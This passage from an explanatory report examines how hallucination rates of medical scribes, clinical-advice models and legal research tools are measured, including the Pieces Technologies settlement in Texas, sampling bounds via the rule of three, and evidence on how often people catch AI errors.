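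Asgari and colleagues don't report the share of notes with at least one hallucination. It can't be above 42%, and it would be about 35% if the errors fell at random. The real share is probably lower because the errors were clustered, with Experiment 5 accounting for 54 of the 191 hallucinations but only one eighteenth of the notes. Experiment 8 had 32 hallucinations per 100 notes, and Experiment 11 had 12. The 1.47% therefore includes results from prompts that nobody would now choose. It also includes the 25 notes that clinicians wrote.

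The comparison with human notes also depends on what is counted. Asgari and colleagues cite earlier research by Moramarco and colleagues, who found that human-written notes averaged one error and four omissions each. They compare this with the 1 major hallucination and 10 major omissions in all 25 notes of Experiment 8, but the human figures include minor errors. With minor errors included, Experiment 8 averaged 0.3 hallucinations and 3.4 omissions per note, which is still better than the human notes, though only slightly for omissions. Notes written by Asgari and colleagues' own clinicians had slightly more major hallucinations than the Experiment 8 notes, and fewer omissions.

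In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) report on a 2024 pilot at the University of California, Davis, in which doctors rated 356 AI-drafted notes from their own clinics. The doctors found omissions in 18% of the drafts and hallucinations in 11.5%. They also graded each error from 0 to 5 by the harm it could do if nobody corrected it. Mistaking an electrocardiogram for an echocardiogram was a 2, adding an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain was a 4, and wrongly telling a patient to continue the current dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, was a 5.

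In 19 of the 356 drafts (5.3%), the doctors found an error they graded 4 or 5. The scribe drafted 7,545 notes during the two-month pilot, so if the rated drafts were typical, about 400 contained a serious error. Doctors could correct these before signing, though clinicians don't notice every error.

As in Asgari and colleagues' study, hallucinations were about twice as likely as omissions to be serious (22% against 11%). But serious omissions didn't outnumber serious hallucinations this time, appearing in 7 drafts compared with 9. The doctors may have missed some serious omissions because they were working from memory, typically about four hours after the visit, and had to remember a fact to notice it was missing.

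Newer products still make such errors. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, put 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and used language models to search the 565 resulting notes for errors. A panel of models then rejected every suspected error for which it could find a reasonable defence, but 31% of the notes still had at least one confirmed error. The share was 43% on the mock consultations that Asgari and colleagues also used.

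The confirmed errors varied widely in severity. In one consultation, a patient with chest pain gave an inaudible answer to a question about allergies, and the scribe recorded an aspirin allergy. That could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack. Another scribe turned "yesterday" into a calendar date, which would rarely matter.

### NOHARM: advice that leaves something out

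Omissions can be even more dangerous when a model gives advice. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested 31 models on 100 cases based on real requests from primary care doctors to specialists at Stanford. For each case, the researchers listed actions a doctor might take, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, for a total of 4,249 actions. Three physicians rated how much each action would help or harm the patient. A model made an error of commission if it recommended a harmful action, and an error of omission if it failed to recommend a necessary one.

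The worst model gave advice with the potential for severe harm in 22% of cases, and the best in about 9%. Omissions made up half of all harmful errors and 77% of the severe ones. A typical severe omission was failing to recommend a critical test, which could delay a diagnosis.

Wu and colleagues also scored an imaginary model that only ever recommended reassurance. Its advice had the potential for severe harm in about 29% of cases, more than that of any real model. Yet its hallucination rate would be 0%, like that of a program that declined every AA-Omniscience question, even though reassurance alone could leave a serious illness untreated.

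Here too, the ranking depends on whether we count errors or cases. Over the 100 cases, the reassuring model made 29 severe errors, while OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-4o mini made about 40 each. By that count, the two real models were more dangerous than doing nothing. But their errors occurred in at most 22% of the cases, so they put fewer patients at risk. If one severe error is enough to injure a patient, the share of cases with a severe error is the better measure.

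Errors of commission can also occur without a false statement, so fact-checking can miss the danger. In one case, a woman with advanced skin cancer had a severe reaction to an infusion of the drug nivolumab and wanted to continue treatment. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested going ahead with the next infusion, with precautions. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 advised holding it and consulting her oncologist, which Wu and colleagues present as the stronger answer.

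In a 2026 revision, Wu and colleagues tested 20 language models and four clinical search tools, and added ten variations of each case. The share of cases with potential for severe harm ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%, and omissions made up over 80% of severe errors. The share for doing nothing was 37%, up from the original version. Doing nothing can't have become more dangerous, so the cases or the scoring must have changed, and the rates in the two versions aren't directly comparable.

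These percentages measure what could happen if a doctor followed the advice as though it were complete, not the share of patients who would be harmed. The model that graded the answers also often counted an action as omitted when the answer only implied it. Doctors leave things out as well. In the first version, ten physicians answered 30 of the cases without AI, and the best model scored about 10 points higher on a safety index out of 100.

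### Are severity grades too subjective?

Wu et al. and Taylor et al. both acknowledge that their harm ratings are subjective. If two doctors would grade the same error differently, the rate of severe errors depends partly on who graded the errors.

The published evidence on agreement is weaker than it looks. Wu and colleagues report that their physicians agreed on 95.5% of the actions that were clearly appropriate or inappropriate. Three physicians rated each action from 1 to 9, and they counted as agreeing if their ratings were within two points of each other. But a 7 means that leaving out the action would do mild harm, an 8 moderate harm and a 9 severe harm, so physicians who chose 7, 8 and 9 count as agreeing even though each chose a different severity. On a stricter test, which allowed only one physician to differ and only by one point, they agreed on 84%.

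Wu and colleagues partly make up for this by calling an error severe only if all three physicians did. Otherwise they lower it by one grade. This makes the severe-harm rate more cautious, but it leaves out errors that two of the three physicians considered severe. They also report a kappa of 0.78 between physicians, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But that kappa measures agreement on whether an answer included a given action, not on how harmful it would be to leave it out.

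Fox and colleagues tested severity grades more directly, on a small sample of 20 missing facts. A physician regraded them on a three-level scale without seeing the original grades, and matched 14. The other six were one level away. Asgari and colleagues don't report how often their two reviewers disagreed, and some of their examples look like close calls. One note's suggestion that smoking might have worsened a patient's cough counted as a minor error, while another's suggestion of a possible flare-up of lung disease, which cited smoking, counted as major. The doctor had said neither, though the second note did add a possible diagnosis.

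Leaving out severity still leaves a subjective judgement, because someone must decide what counts as an error. Fox and colleagues gave the same model the same suspected errors in 115 notes with two different instructions. The model flagged 28% of the notes when told to reject any error that could reasonably be disputed, and 97% when told to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected. Clinicians also disagreed in a study that Fox and colleagues cite, where ten of them judged whether suspected errors in notes were genuine and their agreement was only 0.24 on a scale similar to kappa.

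An unweighted rate also weights errors, but equally, so the invented emergency referral counts as much as the advice to keep taking Advil. Few doctors would defend that. In the revised version's main score, Wu and colleagues give mild, moderate and severe harms weights of 1, 8 and 24. They chose these mainly because nearby weights gave almost the same ranking of models, so the weights don't measure how much worse a severe harm is. But anyone who disagrees with the weights can see them and try others.

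Which experiment did better can depend on the weights given to major and minor errors. Experiment 8 had one major hallucination and seven minor ones, and Experiment 11 had two major and one minor. Judged only by hallucinations, Experiment 8 is better if a major error is more than six times as bad as a minor one, and Experiment 11 is better if it is less than six times as bad. When omissions are also counted, Experiment 11 is better whatever the weights, because it had fewer major errors (2 against 11) and fewer minor ones (55 against 81).

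A scoring system can also hide weights. Asgari and colleagues rated the risk from major errors on a scale of 1 to 5, using a table that combines likelihood and consequence, based on a method for assessing medical devices. An error that could kill one patient but is very unlikely gets a 2, and so does an error of medium likelihood that would cause one patient only a minor upset. A hospital might well want to treat these errors differently, but it couldn't if it saw only the final score.

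Companies have an incentive to grade their own errors leniently, since reclassifying a major error as minor improves the result without changing the product. All the researchers in Asgari and colleagues' study worked for Tortus AI, and the first prompts they tested came from its product. These ties are a good reason to have outside clinicians regrade a sample, though they aren't evidence of lenient grading. A company's claim about severe errors can also have legal consequences, as it did for Pieces Technologies, a hospital software company that reached a settlement with Texas.

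A developer can make severity grades much easier to check by publishing the number of errors at each grade, with examples, alongside any overall score. The hospital could then have its own doctors regrade the examples and apply weights that suit its patients. For example, it might treat every missing allergy as severe.

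## Pieces Technologies: a severe-hallucination rate under legal challenge

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells hospitals software that summarises patients' records. It advertised a hallucination rate that counted only severe errors, which should be more useful to a hospital than a rate that counts every error equally. Pieces said this rate was below 1 per 100,000, and the state of Texas challenged that figure.

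### The advertised rate

The software writes a "working summary" of about 100 words on a patient's hospital stay, however long or complicated (Pieces Technologies' *Pieces AI solution integrated within Children's Health pediatric inpatient clinical operations*). Doctors, nurses and case managers use these summaries when they hand patients over to the next shift or plan to send them home.

In August 2023, Pieces Technologies (2023) announced that it had generated a million summaries in seven months, with a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 0.1%. Later that year, Dallas Innovates' *Irving's Pieces Technologies Launches 'Sculpted AI' for Health Systems* reported the company's severe rate as "under 0.001%", a hundred times lower. The product may have improved that much, since the company's chief executive, Ruben Amarasingham, had said in August that the error rate was falling rapidly.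 But the August announcement also gave the rate as "<.001" without a percent sign, which equals 0.1%, so someone may have later added a percent sign by mistake. The published figures don't show which explanation is right.

Pieces also did not always include the word "severe". In the line with "<.001", it called the figure a "hallucination rate", which would include minor errors and so be a much stronger claim.

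### The allegation and the denial

On September 18, 2024, Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton's office announced a settlement with Pieces in a press release. The office said that at least four major Texas hospitals were giving Pieces their patients' data in real time. It said its investigation had found that the company's accuracy figures were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals about the accuracy and safety of its products.

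The press release gives no estimate of the true rate and doesn't explain how the investigators reached their conclusion. They may have found severe errors that Pieces had missed, disagreed with its definition of "severe", or decided that it had checked too few summaries. Missed errors would suggest that the product was more dangerous than advertised, while checking too few summaries would mean only that nobody knew the rate.

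Pieces told the HIPAA Journal, a trade publication on medical privacy, that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and believed it had stated its hallucination rate accurately. It accused Paxton's office of misrepresenting the agreement, which Pieces said concerned only the hallucination rate and didn't mention the safety of its products.

Pieces had a point, because a wrong rate doesn't show that any patient was hurt. But an understated rate can still affect safety, because nurses who trust the figure have little reason to check the summaries.

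The company described its method only briefly. In the August announcement, it credited its low rate to a combination of techniques, including human supervision and "adversarial AI", which usually means that one model looks for faults in another's work. It also guaranteed the rate in its contracts through a program called SafeRead. After the settlement, it said that it classified hallucinations by the risk they posed and that the industry had no common severity scale (Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement*). That is a fair reason for Pieces to use its own scale, but it also means that a hospital couldn't know what "severe" meant unless Pieces explained it.

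### What the settlement requires

The settlement is an assurance of voluntary compliance, a written promise a company makes to the state instead of going to trial. Texas's consumer protection law allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation (Privacy World, *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims*, 2024), but Pieces paid none.

If Pieces advertises a metric about the output of its generative AI, it must clearly disclose what the metric means and how the company calculates it, or it can hire an independent auditor and limit its marketing to claims that the auditor's findings support. Pieces also promised not to mislead customers about the accuracy of its products or how it tests them.

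Whichever option it chooses, Pieces must give current and future customers documents that explain:

- what each product is for, and what kinds of data and models Pieces used to train it
- its known or reasonably knowable limitations, including the risk that a wrong output injures a patient
- misuses that could make wrong outputs or harm more likely

The agreement lasts five years, though the attorney general can end it after one year if Pieces asks.

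The disclosure option is probably more useful to a hospital than the audit. A hospital that knows how a metric is defined and calculated can judge whether the metric suits its patients. An auditor could correctly confirm a rate based on a definition of "severe" that the hospital would reject.

The settlement sets rules for what Pieces may advertise, but it neither confirms nor refutes the advertised rate of 1 per 100,000, and no court decided whether that rate was true. Under the statute, reproduced in Public.Law's *Tex. Bus. and Com. Code Section 17.58*, a district court has to approve an assurance, but the assurance isn't an admission that the company broke the law. If Pieces later broke its promises, the state could use the breach as initial evidence of a violation, which Pieces would then have to rebut.

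### Who decides what is severe

The definition of "severe" alone can change the rate by a factor of hundreds. Suppose a million summaries contain 2,000 errors that could change a patient's treatment. Of these, 100 could cause lasting injury, and five of those 100 could be fatal.

| Definition of a severe error | Severe errors | Rate per 100,000 summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Could change treatment | 2,000 | 200 |
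| Could cause lasting injury | 100 | 10 |
| Could kill | 5 | 0.5 |

All three definitions are defensible, but only the last gives a rate below 1 per 100,000. A hospital that assumed the first definition would be wrong by a factor of 400.

Disagreement between graders affects the rate less than the definition of a severe hallucination does, at least when the graders share a scale. *HalluCXR* (2026), a test of models that interpret chest X-rays, gives a hallucination the highest grade, 3, if it could lead to the wrong treatment or a missed finding. When two language models judged the same outputs, they agreed on that grade 76.1% of the time. Disagreement of that size might change a rate by a quarter or a third, but not by a factor of 400.

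Another company, Abridge, makes an AI scribe and has published its guidelines for classifying unsupported claims in notes. If a patient takes metformin and has regular blood sugar tests, mentioning diabetes in the note is a reasonable inference. Writing that the patient denies chest pain, when the patient reported it, is a clear error and more concerning. A hospital's doctors can read such examples and decide whether they agree.

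Pieces' figure is also far below what doctors have found in other products. In the University of California, Davis pilot described earlier, 9 of 356 drafts (about 2.5%) contained a hallucination that doctors graded 4 or 5 out of 5 for potential harm. That rate is about 2,500 times the maximum Pieces advertised. The comparison is rough because the Davis scribe worked from conversations and wrote longer notes. Still, the gap is so large that a hospital should suspect Pieces used a narrower definition or searched less thoroughly for errors before crediting it with a better model.

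### The rule of three

Even with an agreed definition, showing that a rate is this low takes a very large sample. Suppose a fraction p of all summaries contain a severe error, and reviewers who would notice any such error read n summaries chosen independently. The chance that one summary has no severe error is 1 − p, so the chance that none of the n summaries has one is (1 − p)ⁿ.

If the reviewers find nothing, p is probably small, but it needn't be zero. The usual upper limit is the value of p at which a clean result would have had only a 5% chance:

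(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if reviewers find no severe error in n independent summaries, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/n. To support a claim of "under 1 per 100,000", they need to read about 300,000 summaries without finding a severe error.

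Finding no severe hallucinations in 100,000 summaries would not be enough to show that the true rate is below the advertised maximum of 1 per 100,000. If the rate were exactly 1 per 100,000, reviewers would have a 37% chance of finding none in a sample that size. If it were 2 per 100,000, they would still have a 14% chance.

| Claim by Pieces | Clean summaries needed |
|---|---|
| Under 0.1% (August 2023) | 3,000 |
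| Under 0.001% (later in 2023) | 300,000 |
| Under 1 per million (the company's stated goal) | 3 million |

The required sample grows if reviewers find any severe errors. To keep the upper bound at 1 per 100,000, they would need to read about 474,000 summaries if they found one severe error and about 630,000 if they found two.

Pieces had enough summaries for such a review. It had drafted over 2 million by the time it advertised the 0.001% rate, so a sample of 300,000 would have been about 15% of them. Reading the sample would have been harder. Clinical Trials Arena's *Hallucinations in AI-generated medical summaries remain a grave concern* describes a study by the University of Massachusetts Amherst and the company Mendel in which a trained clinician took an average of 92 minutes to mark the errors in one AI-written summary. At that speed, 300,000 summaries would take 460,000 hours, or a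 year's work for about 230 people. A 100-word summary should take less time, though the reviewer would still have to check it against the patient's record. At five minutes each, the summaries would take 25,000 hours, or a year's work for about a dozen people.

### When reviewers miss errors

The rule of three assumes that reviewers notice every severe error. If they miss half, the chance that they find one in a given summary falls from p to p/2. Replacing p with p/2 in the derivation gives p ≈ 6/n, so the required sample doubles.

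| Share of severe errors that reviewers catch | Upper bound after 300,000 apparently clean summaries | Summaries needed to support "under 1 per 100,000" |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 per 100,000 | 300,000 |
| 50% | 2 per 100,000 | 600,000 |
| 10% | 10 per 100,000 | 3 million |

Reviewing more summaries makes up for missed errors only if the company knows what share of errors its reviewers miss. Suppose Pieces had checked all 2 million summaries and found 16 severe errors, a rate of 0.8 per 100,000. If its reviewers had caught only half of the severe errors, the actual total would have been 32, a rate of 1.6 per 100,000, and the advertised claim would have been false even though Pieces had reviewed every summary.

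Both people and software miss errors. In the Massachusetts study, Mendel's detection program found hallucinations that human experts had missed, though it also tended to overcount. In *HalluCXR*, an automatic check caught only about 68–85% of one tested model's hallucinations, so the researchers warn that that model's severity rates may be too low.

A company could estimate what share of errors its reviewers miss by planting known errors. If it added 100 severe errors to the summaries awaiting review and the reviewers caught 60, it could assume that they miss about 40% of similar real ones. The planted errors would have to be as hard to spot as the real ones, which is difficult to ensure.

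Reports from hospital staff are easier to collect, but they are weak evidence. In Pieces' August announcement, the chief medical officer of a Houston Methodist hospital praised the "low percentage of edits" that clinicians had made to the summaries. Few edits could mean that the summaries had few errors, or that busy clinicians seldom compared them with the records. The contractual guarantee gives Pieces a financial reason to be accurate, but it has a similar weakness, because a hospital can presumably make a claim only for an error that somebody has noticed.

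### Fourteen summaries per patient

According to the August announcement, Pieces had written its million summaries for about 72,000 patients, or roughly 14 each. If each error affected a different patient, a rate of 1 severe error per 100,000 summaries would mean about one patient in 7,200. At the earlier limit of 0.1%, it could have been as many as one patient in 72.

The software may also repeat its errors. If it misreads a record on Monday and reports a disease the patient doesn't have, it may well make the same mistake on Tuesday. The rule of three requires independent cases, and the 14 summaries for one patient would then not be independent. In the extreme case, where a patient's summaries are either all right or all wrong, 300,000 summaries would amount to only about 21,600 independent cases, and the upper bound would rise from 1 to about 14 per 100,000. A reviewer could avoid this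 problem by checking one summary for each of 300,000 patients, but in August 2023 Pieces had less than a quarter of that number of patients.

A hospital can't collect a sample of this size either, but it could find evidence against the claim with a much smaller one. If its doctors check one summary for each of 300 patients and find no severe errors, they can conclude from the rule of three only that the rate is probably below 1%, which is a thousand times the advertised limit. But if the rate were below 1 per 100,000, they would have less than a 0.3% chance of finding even one severe error. A single confirmed case would be strong evidence against the claim, as long as the hospital and the company meant the same thing by "severe".

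### After the settlement

The case doesn't seem to have driven hospitals away. Pieces had produced 5.4 million summaries shortly before the settlement, according to Pieces Technologies (2024). In 2025, MetroHealth, a public hospital system in Ohio, chose the company's software, and by then the total was over 6.7 million. This shows that hospitals find the product useful, but the number of summaries isn't evidence that they are accurate unless someone has checked them.

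Smarter Technologies, which sells software for hospital billing, bought Pieces in September 2025. It gave no hallucination rate in its announcement, but promised that a new product built on Pieces' software ensures "every note is accurate". Taken literally, that means an error rate of zero, which no one could prove by sampling. The Texas agreement requires an explanation only for metrics, so a company can avoid that duty by advertising without numbers. The agreement's ban on misleading claims would still apply to Pieces.

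## Errors that users miss: legal citations and clinical advice

An error does far less harm if someone notices it before acting on it. Law is a good field for studying how often people notice errors, because lawyers cite their sources and anyone can look up a citation. The field has also had a dispute similar to the Pieces one, over research tools advertised as free of hallucinations.

### Research tools sold as hallucination-free

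LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters dominate legal research in the US. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" from its product Lexis+ AI. A Thomson Reuters executive said that retrieval-augmented generation cut hallucinations "to nearly zero" in AI-Assisted Research, a product the company sells through its Westlaw database.

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested these claims in the spring of 2024 with 202 questions about US law. They registered the questions beforehand to guard against keeping only the ones the tools got wrong. Eighty were general questions, some from bar exam courses, and 70 were about recent changes in the law or points on which courts disagree. Another 30 were about simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The last 22 had a false premise, including one about a pedestrian charged with theft for absorbing light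 that would otherwise have fallen on solar panels.

The researchers graded every answer by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support the claim. They counted it as incomplete if the tool declined to answer or gave correct information without citing anything. The last row of the table can be calculated from the other rows.

| Share of answers | Lexis+ AI | AI-Assisted Research (Westlaw) | Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) |
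|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 65% | 42% | 20% |
| Incomplete | 18% | 25% | 62% |
| Hallucinated | 17% | 33% | 17% |
| Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers | 21% | 44% | 46% |

All three tools hallucinated less than GPT-4, which had no legal database to consult. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated at the same rate across all questions. But Ask Practical Law AI, which searches only articles written by the company's own lawyers, gave a complete answer to little more than a third of the questions. Nearly half of its complete answers contained a hallucination, compared with about a fifth of Lexis+ AI's.

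The Westlaw tool wrote the longest answers, averaging 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI. If every stretch of text were equally likely to contain a hallucination, Lexis+ AI's rate would be about 26% at Westlaw's length, so length could account for a little over half of the gap between the two tools' hallucination rates. This explanation doesn't help lawyers much, because longer answers also take longer to check.

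Magesh and colleagues chose hard questions and don't present their hallucination rates as estimates for everyday use. They wanted to know whether retrieval had solved the problem, and 202 questions were enough to show that it hadn't. A fourth person, who regraded 48 answers without seeing the original grades, agreed with 85% of them. The products have changed since 2024, so the percentages are out of date, but the kinds of error are still worth studying.

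### Real cases that don't support the claim

Before the main test, the researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. It named a real case with a genuine citation, but another judge wrote the opinion, and hardly any later court has cited it. A lawyer who checked only that the case existed would have found it in seconds and missed these errors.

Several wrong answers in the main test stated the opposite of the law. According to the Westlaw tool, the Supreme Court held in *Robers v. United States* that collateral handed to a lender counts as a return of part of the loan money. The court held the opposite. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against sleeping on state-owned land as if it were in force, and cited the case in which the state's supreme court struck it down. A user who opened that link and skimmed the first pages could easily have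 found the law described there and felt reassured.

A lawyer has to check that a cited case exists, that no later court has overruled it, and that it supports the claim. Software can do the first check almost perfectly and much of the second, but the third requires reading the case. Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* warns that KeyCite, Thomson Reuters' tool for checking whether a case is still good law, won't flag a real case cited for the wrong point, and that someone skimming the case may miss the error too.

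The tools sometimes made the third check harder. Some Westlaw answers stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software added citations after writing the text and left out any that KeyCite had flagged. If so, a feature meant to keep bad cases out of the answer removed the citations from the claims most likely to be wrong.

Reasoning errors contributed to 61% of the Westlaw tool's hallucinations. In these cases, the tool had often found relevant documents and then misread them, for example by presenting a defendant's promise as the court's ruling. The sources listed under such an answer would look fine. *HalluHard* similarly found that web search removed most invented references but left many claims that the cited source didn't support.

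### The companies' replies and a newer test

Thomson Reuters replied that AI-Assisted Research was about 90% accurate in the company's own tests, in which two lawyers graded each answer and a third settled disagreements. It suggested that the researchers had asked kinds of questions that customers rarely or never ask. That could explain part of the gap between 90% and 42%. The definition of accuracy could explain more, because Magesh and colleagues didn't count incomplete answers as accurate. If Thomson Reuters did, its 90% should be compared with 67%, the share of answers in the study that were either accurate or incomplete. The company's reply didn't include its test questions or its definition of accuracy.

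Thomson Reuters also argued that users can typically identify wrong answers quickly from the listed references and KeyCite. If that were true, a high error rate would matter much less. As evidence, the company reported that customers were very positive even when they found inaccuracies themselves, but this doesn't show how many they missed. Magesh and colleagues think errors attached to real sources are potentially more dangerous than invented cases because they are harder to spot. Neither side measured how many errors lawyers catch.

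In *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*, LexisNexis instead promised "not perfection, but that all linked legal citations are hallucination-free," meaning that every link leads to a real document. Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool could keep such a promise by citing *Brown v. Board of Education*, the school segregation case, in answer to every question.

Some of the criticism was fair. The first version of the study tested only one Thomson Reuters product, Ask Practical Law AI, but quoted the executive's "nearly zero" claim, which was about another, AI-Assisted Research. LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) describes the complaint. The researchers had asked for access to AI-Assisted Research three times, and Thomson Reuters had refused. When the company later granted access, they found that AI-Assisted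 Research hallucinated about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI.

A newer test was more favourable to the software. In July 2025, the testing company Vals AI put 200 US legal research questions to ChatGPT and three specialised products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage (Vals AI's *VLAIR*). Lawyers answered the same questions without generative AI. Alexi reports that its answers were accurate 80% of the time and the lawyers' 71%. This human comparison, which Magesh and colleagues did not have, shows that a lawyer who distrusts the software and does the research alone will also make mistakes.

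But Vals AI's results can't show whether the products that Magesh and colleagues tested have improved, because neither LexisNexis nor Thomson Reuters is among the four. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part and then didn't want its results made public. If vendors can withdraw after seeing their scores, the published scores will make the market look better than it is.

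The overall score also combines accuracy, weighted at 50%, with the quality of the cited sources, at 40%, and presentation, at 10% (LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025)). In principle, a wrong answer could score up to 50% if it had respectable sources and a clear layout, which also make a reader likely to believe it.

### Counting the errors that courts caught

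Damien Charlotin, a French researcher who teaches legal data analysis, keeps a public list of court decisions about AI-generated falsehoods. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that the list contained 2,334 cases by late November 2026. In October, Vaquill AI (2026) counted 2,184 cases, of which 1,492, or about two thirds, were from the US. Charlotin told Robert that American court records are easier to get, so the US share is weak evidence of which country's lawyers are the most careless.

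The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca*, from 2023. Two New York lawyers cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the other side couldn't find them, the lawyers submitted purported copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm a total of $5,000.

*AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's list, includes a case only if a court discusses the problem. The court must generally have found, or at least implied, that a party relied on hallucinated material, though Charlotin includes some unconfirmed cases as a judgement call. The list therefore omits fabrications that nobody noticed and those that a lawyer withdrew before the judge wrote about them. OpenAI's sets of user-flagged errors likewise omit errors that users didn't notice.

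The list also has no denominator. Clio, a company that sells software to law firms, tries to supply one in *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*. It divides the roughly 40 million US cases filed since the start of 2023 by the about 955 American cases then on the list, and gets one documented hallucination per 41,000 cases. Clio concedes that the true number is almost certainly higher because courts don't catch every hallucination. The denominator is also too large, since it includes cases in which nobody used AI.

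To calculate a hallucination rate for AI-assisted cases from the list, we would need to know how many cases involved AI-written filings and what share of the fabrications courts caught. The table shows how much the rate depends on these two unknowns.

| Share of cases with an AI-assisted filing | Share of fabrications caught | Cases with a fabrication, out of AI-assisted cases |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 1 in 41,000 |
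| 25% | 50% | about 1 in 5,100 |
| 10% | 5% | about 1 in 200 |

Nothing in the list rules out any of these rows. The first is really a minimum.

Matthew Lee, an English barrister, keeps a list of confirmed and suspected UK cases involving AI hallucinations and fake citations, which reached 100 entries in October. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), 64% of the entries involve people or companies without a lawyer and 18% involve lawyers. Lee warns that these figures don't establish comparative error rates, so they don't show that lawyers are more careful. People without lawyers may use AI more.

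### Why the count is falling

Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. He attributes the decline mostly to better models and tools, and he doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered. Models probably do invent fewer references than they used to. Stanford researchers found that the newest ones hardly ever do, according to Vladimir Gubailovsky in the Russian magazine TechInsider.

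Part of the fall may be due to cases being added to the list late. The list grew by 879 cases between May 17 and November 23, when Robert's article was published. If the second-quarter cases were spread evenly, only about 700 of the year's cases dated from after May 17, so Charlotin probably added 170 or more older cases that he had missed. The counts for the latest quarters may rise in the same way.

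The errors may also be changing. In February 2026, the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, observed that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or false statements about the law. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) describes these as difficult to discover. An invented case is the easiest kind of fabrication to catch, because the other side's lawyer searches for it and finds nothing, but a wrong account of a real case can pass that search.

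Even courts can miss invented citations. Belanger (2025), in *It’s “frighteningly likely” many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says*, describes a Georgia order in favour of a party who had apparently relied on invented cases, which was overturned only on appeal. Courts should be better than most places at catching errors, since the other side is paid to find them, whereas a doctor's note has no opposing reader.

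Auditing references is a better way to count invented ones than waiting for readers to complain. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 references from 2025 were hallucinated. It also found that moderators of preprint sites and scientific journals had caught only a fraction of the invented references. Researchers could audit a random sample of court filings in the same way, but this would detect only sources that don't exist. Lawyers would have to read the real sources to check whether the filings represent them accurately.

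### How well people catch errors

Researchers can directly measure how often people notice errors by giving them answers already known to be wrong. The clearest example in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, is a study in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each to a standard category. A supposed AI system suggested a category for every image. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

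| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists misread more than half of the images that came with an incorrect suggestion. The tendency to accept a machine's advice over contrary evidence is called automation bias. It does not explain the whole drop in accuracy between images with correct suggestions and images with incorrect ones, because a correct suggestion also helps with an image that a radiologist would have misread alone.

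The system was a simulation, not a language model, and it was wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate. The review considers it plausible that a language model would mislead people more, since fluent and assured text can convey more confidence than it deserves, but the studies it found didn't test this directly.

Experiments show that readers trust language models too much. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Smyth, 2024) compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's internal confidence, using multiple-choice and short-answer questions. People overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the model's usual explanations. Longer explanations raised their confidence further, even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. If the same holds for lawyers, the Westlaw tool's long answers would be both the most likely to contain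 an error and the most convincing.

Results from working clinics are more encouraging, though harder to interpret. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which some patients used a chatbot before seeing a specialist. If doctors had copied the chatbot's assessments, their notes should have differed from those of doctors without it. A program used to tell the notes apart did little better than chance, and the researchers found no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. So automation bias isn't inevitable, but the comparison measures copying, and doctors who ignored the chatbot completely would have produced the same result.

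Doctors can also distrust a model too much. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites an earlier randomised study in which access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, even though the model did well alone. A user who rejects every answer catches every error but gains nothing from the tool, so a good test of how well people detect errors should include correct answers and count how many they wrongly reject.

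Several health systems have tried letting a model draft replies to patients' messages. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in these pilots used few of the drafts and needed to edit nearly all of them before sending. Frequent editing is a good sign because it shows that clinicians read the drafts, but it doesn't prove that they catch the dangerous errors. A doctor could shorten a draft and add a friendlier greeting but leave a wrong dose in place, and the draft would still count as edited.

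### Why rarer errors may be easier to miss

If models keep improving, users will see fewer errors, and they may get worse at noticing the ones that remain. Psychologists have long studied a similar problem, called the low-prevalence effect, in airport screeners and radiologists, who look for things that are rarely there. In a typical experiment, volunteers search cluttered images for a particular object. They miss a much larger share of the objects when only a few of the images contain one than when half do.

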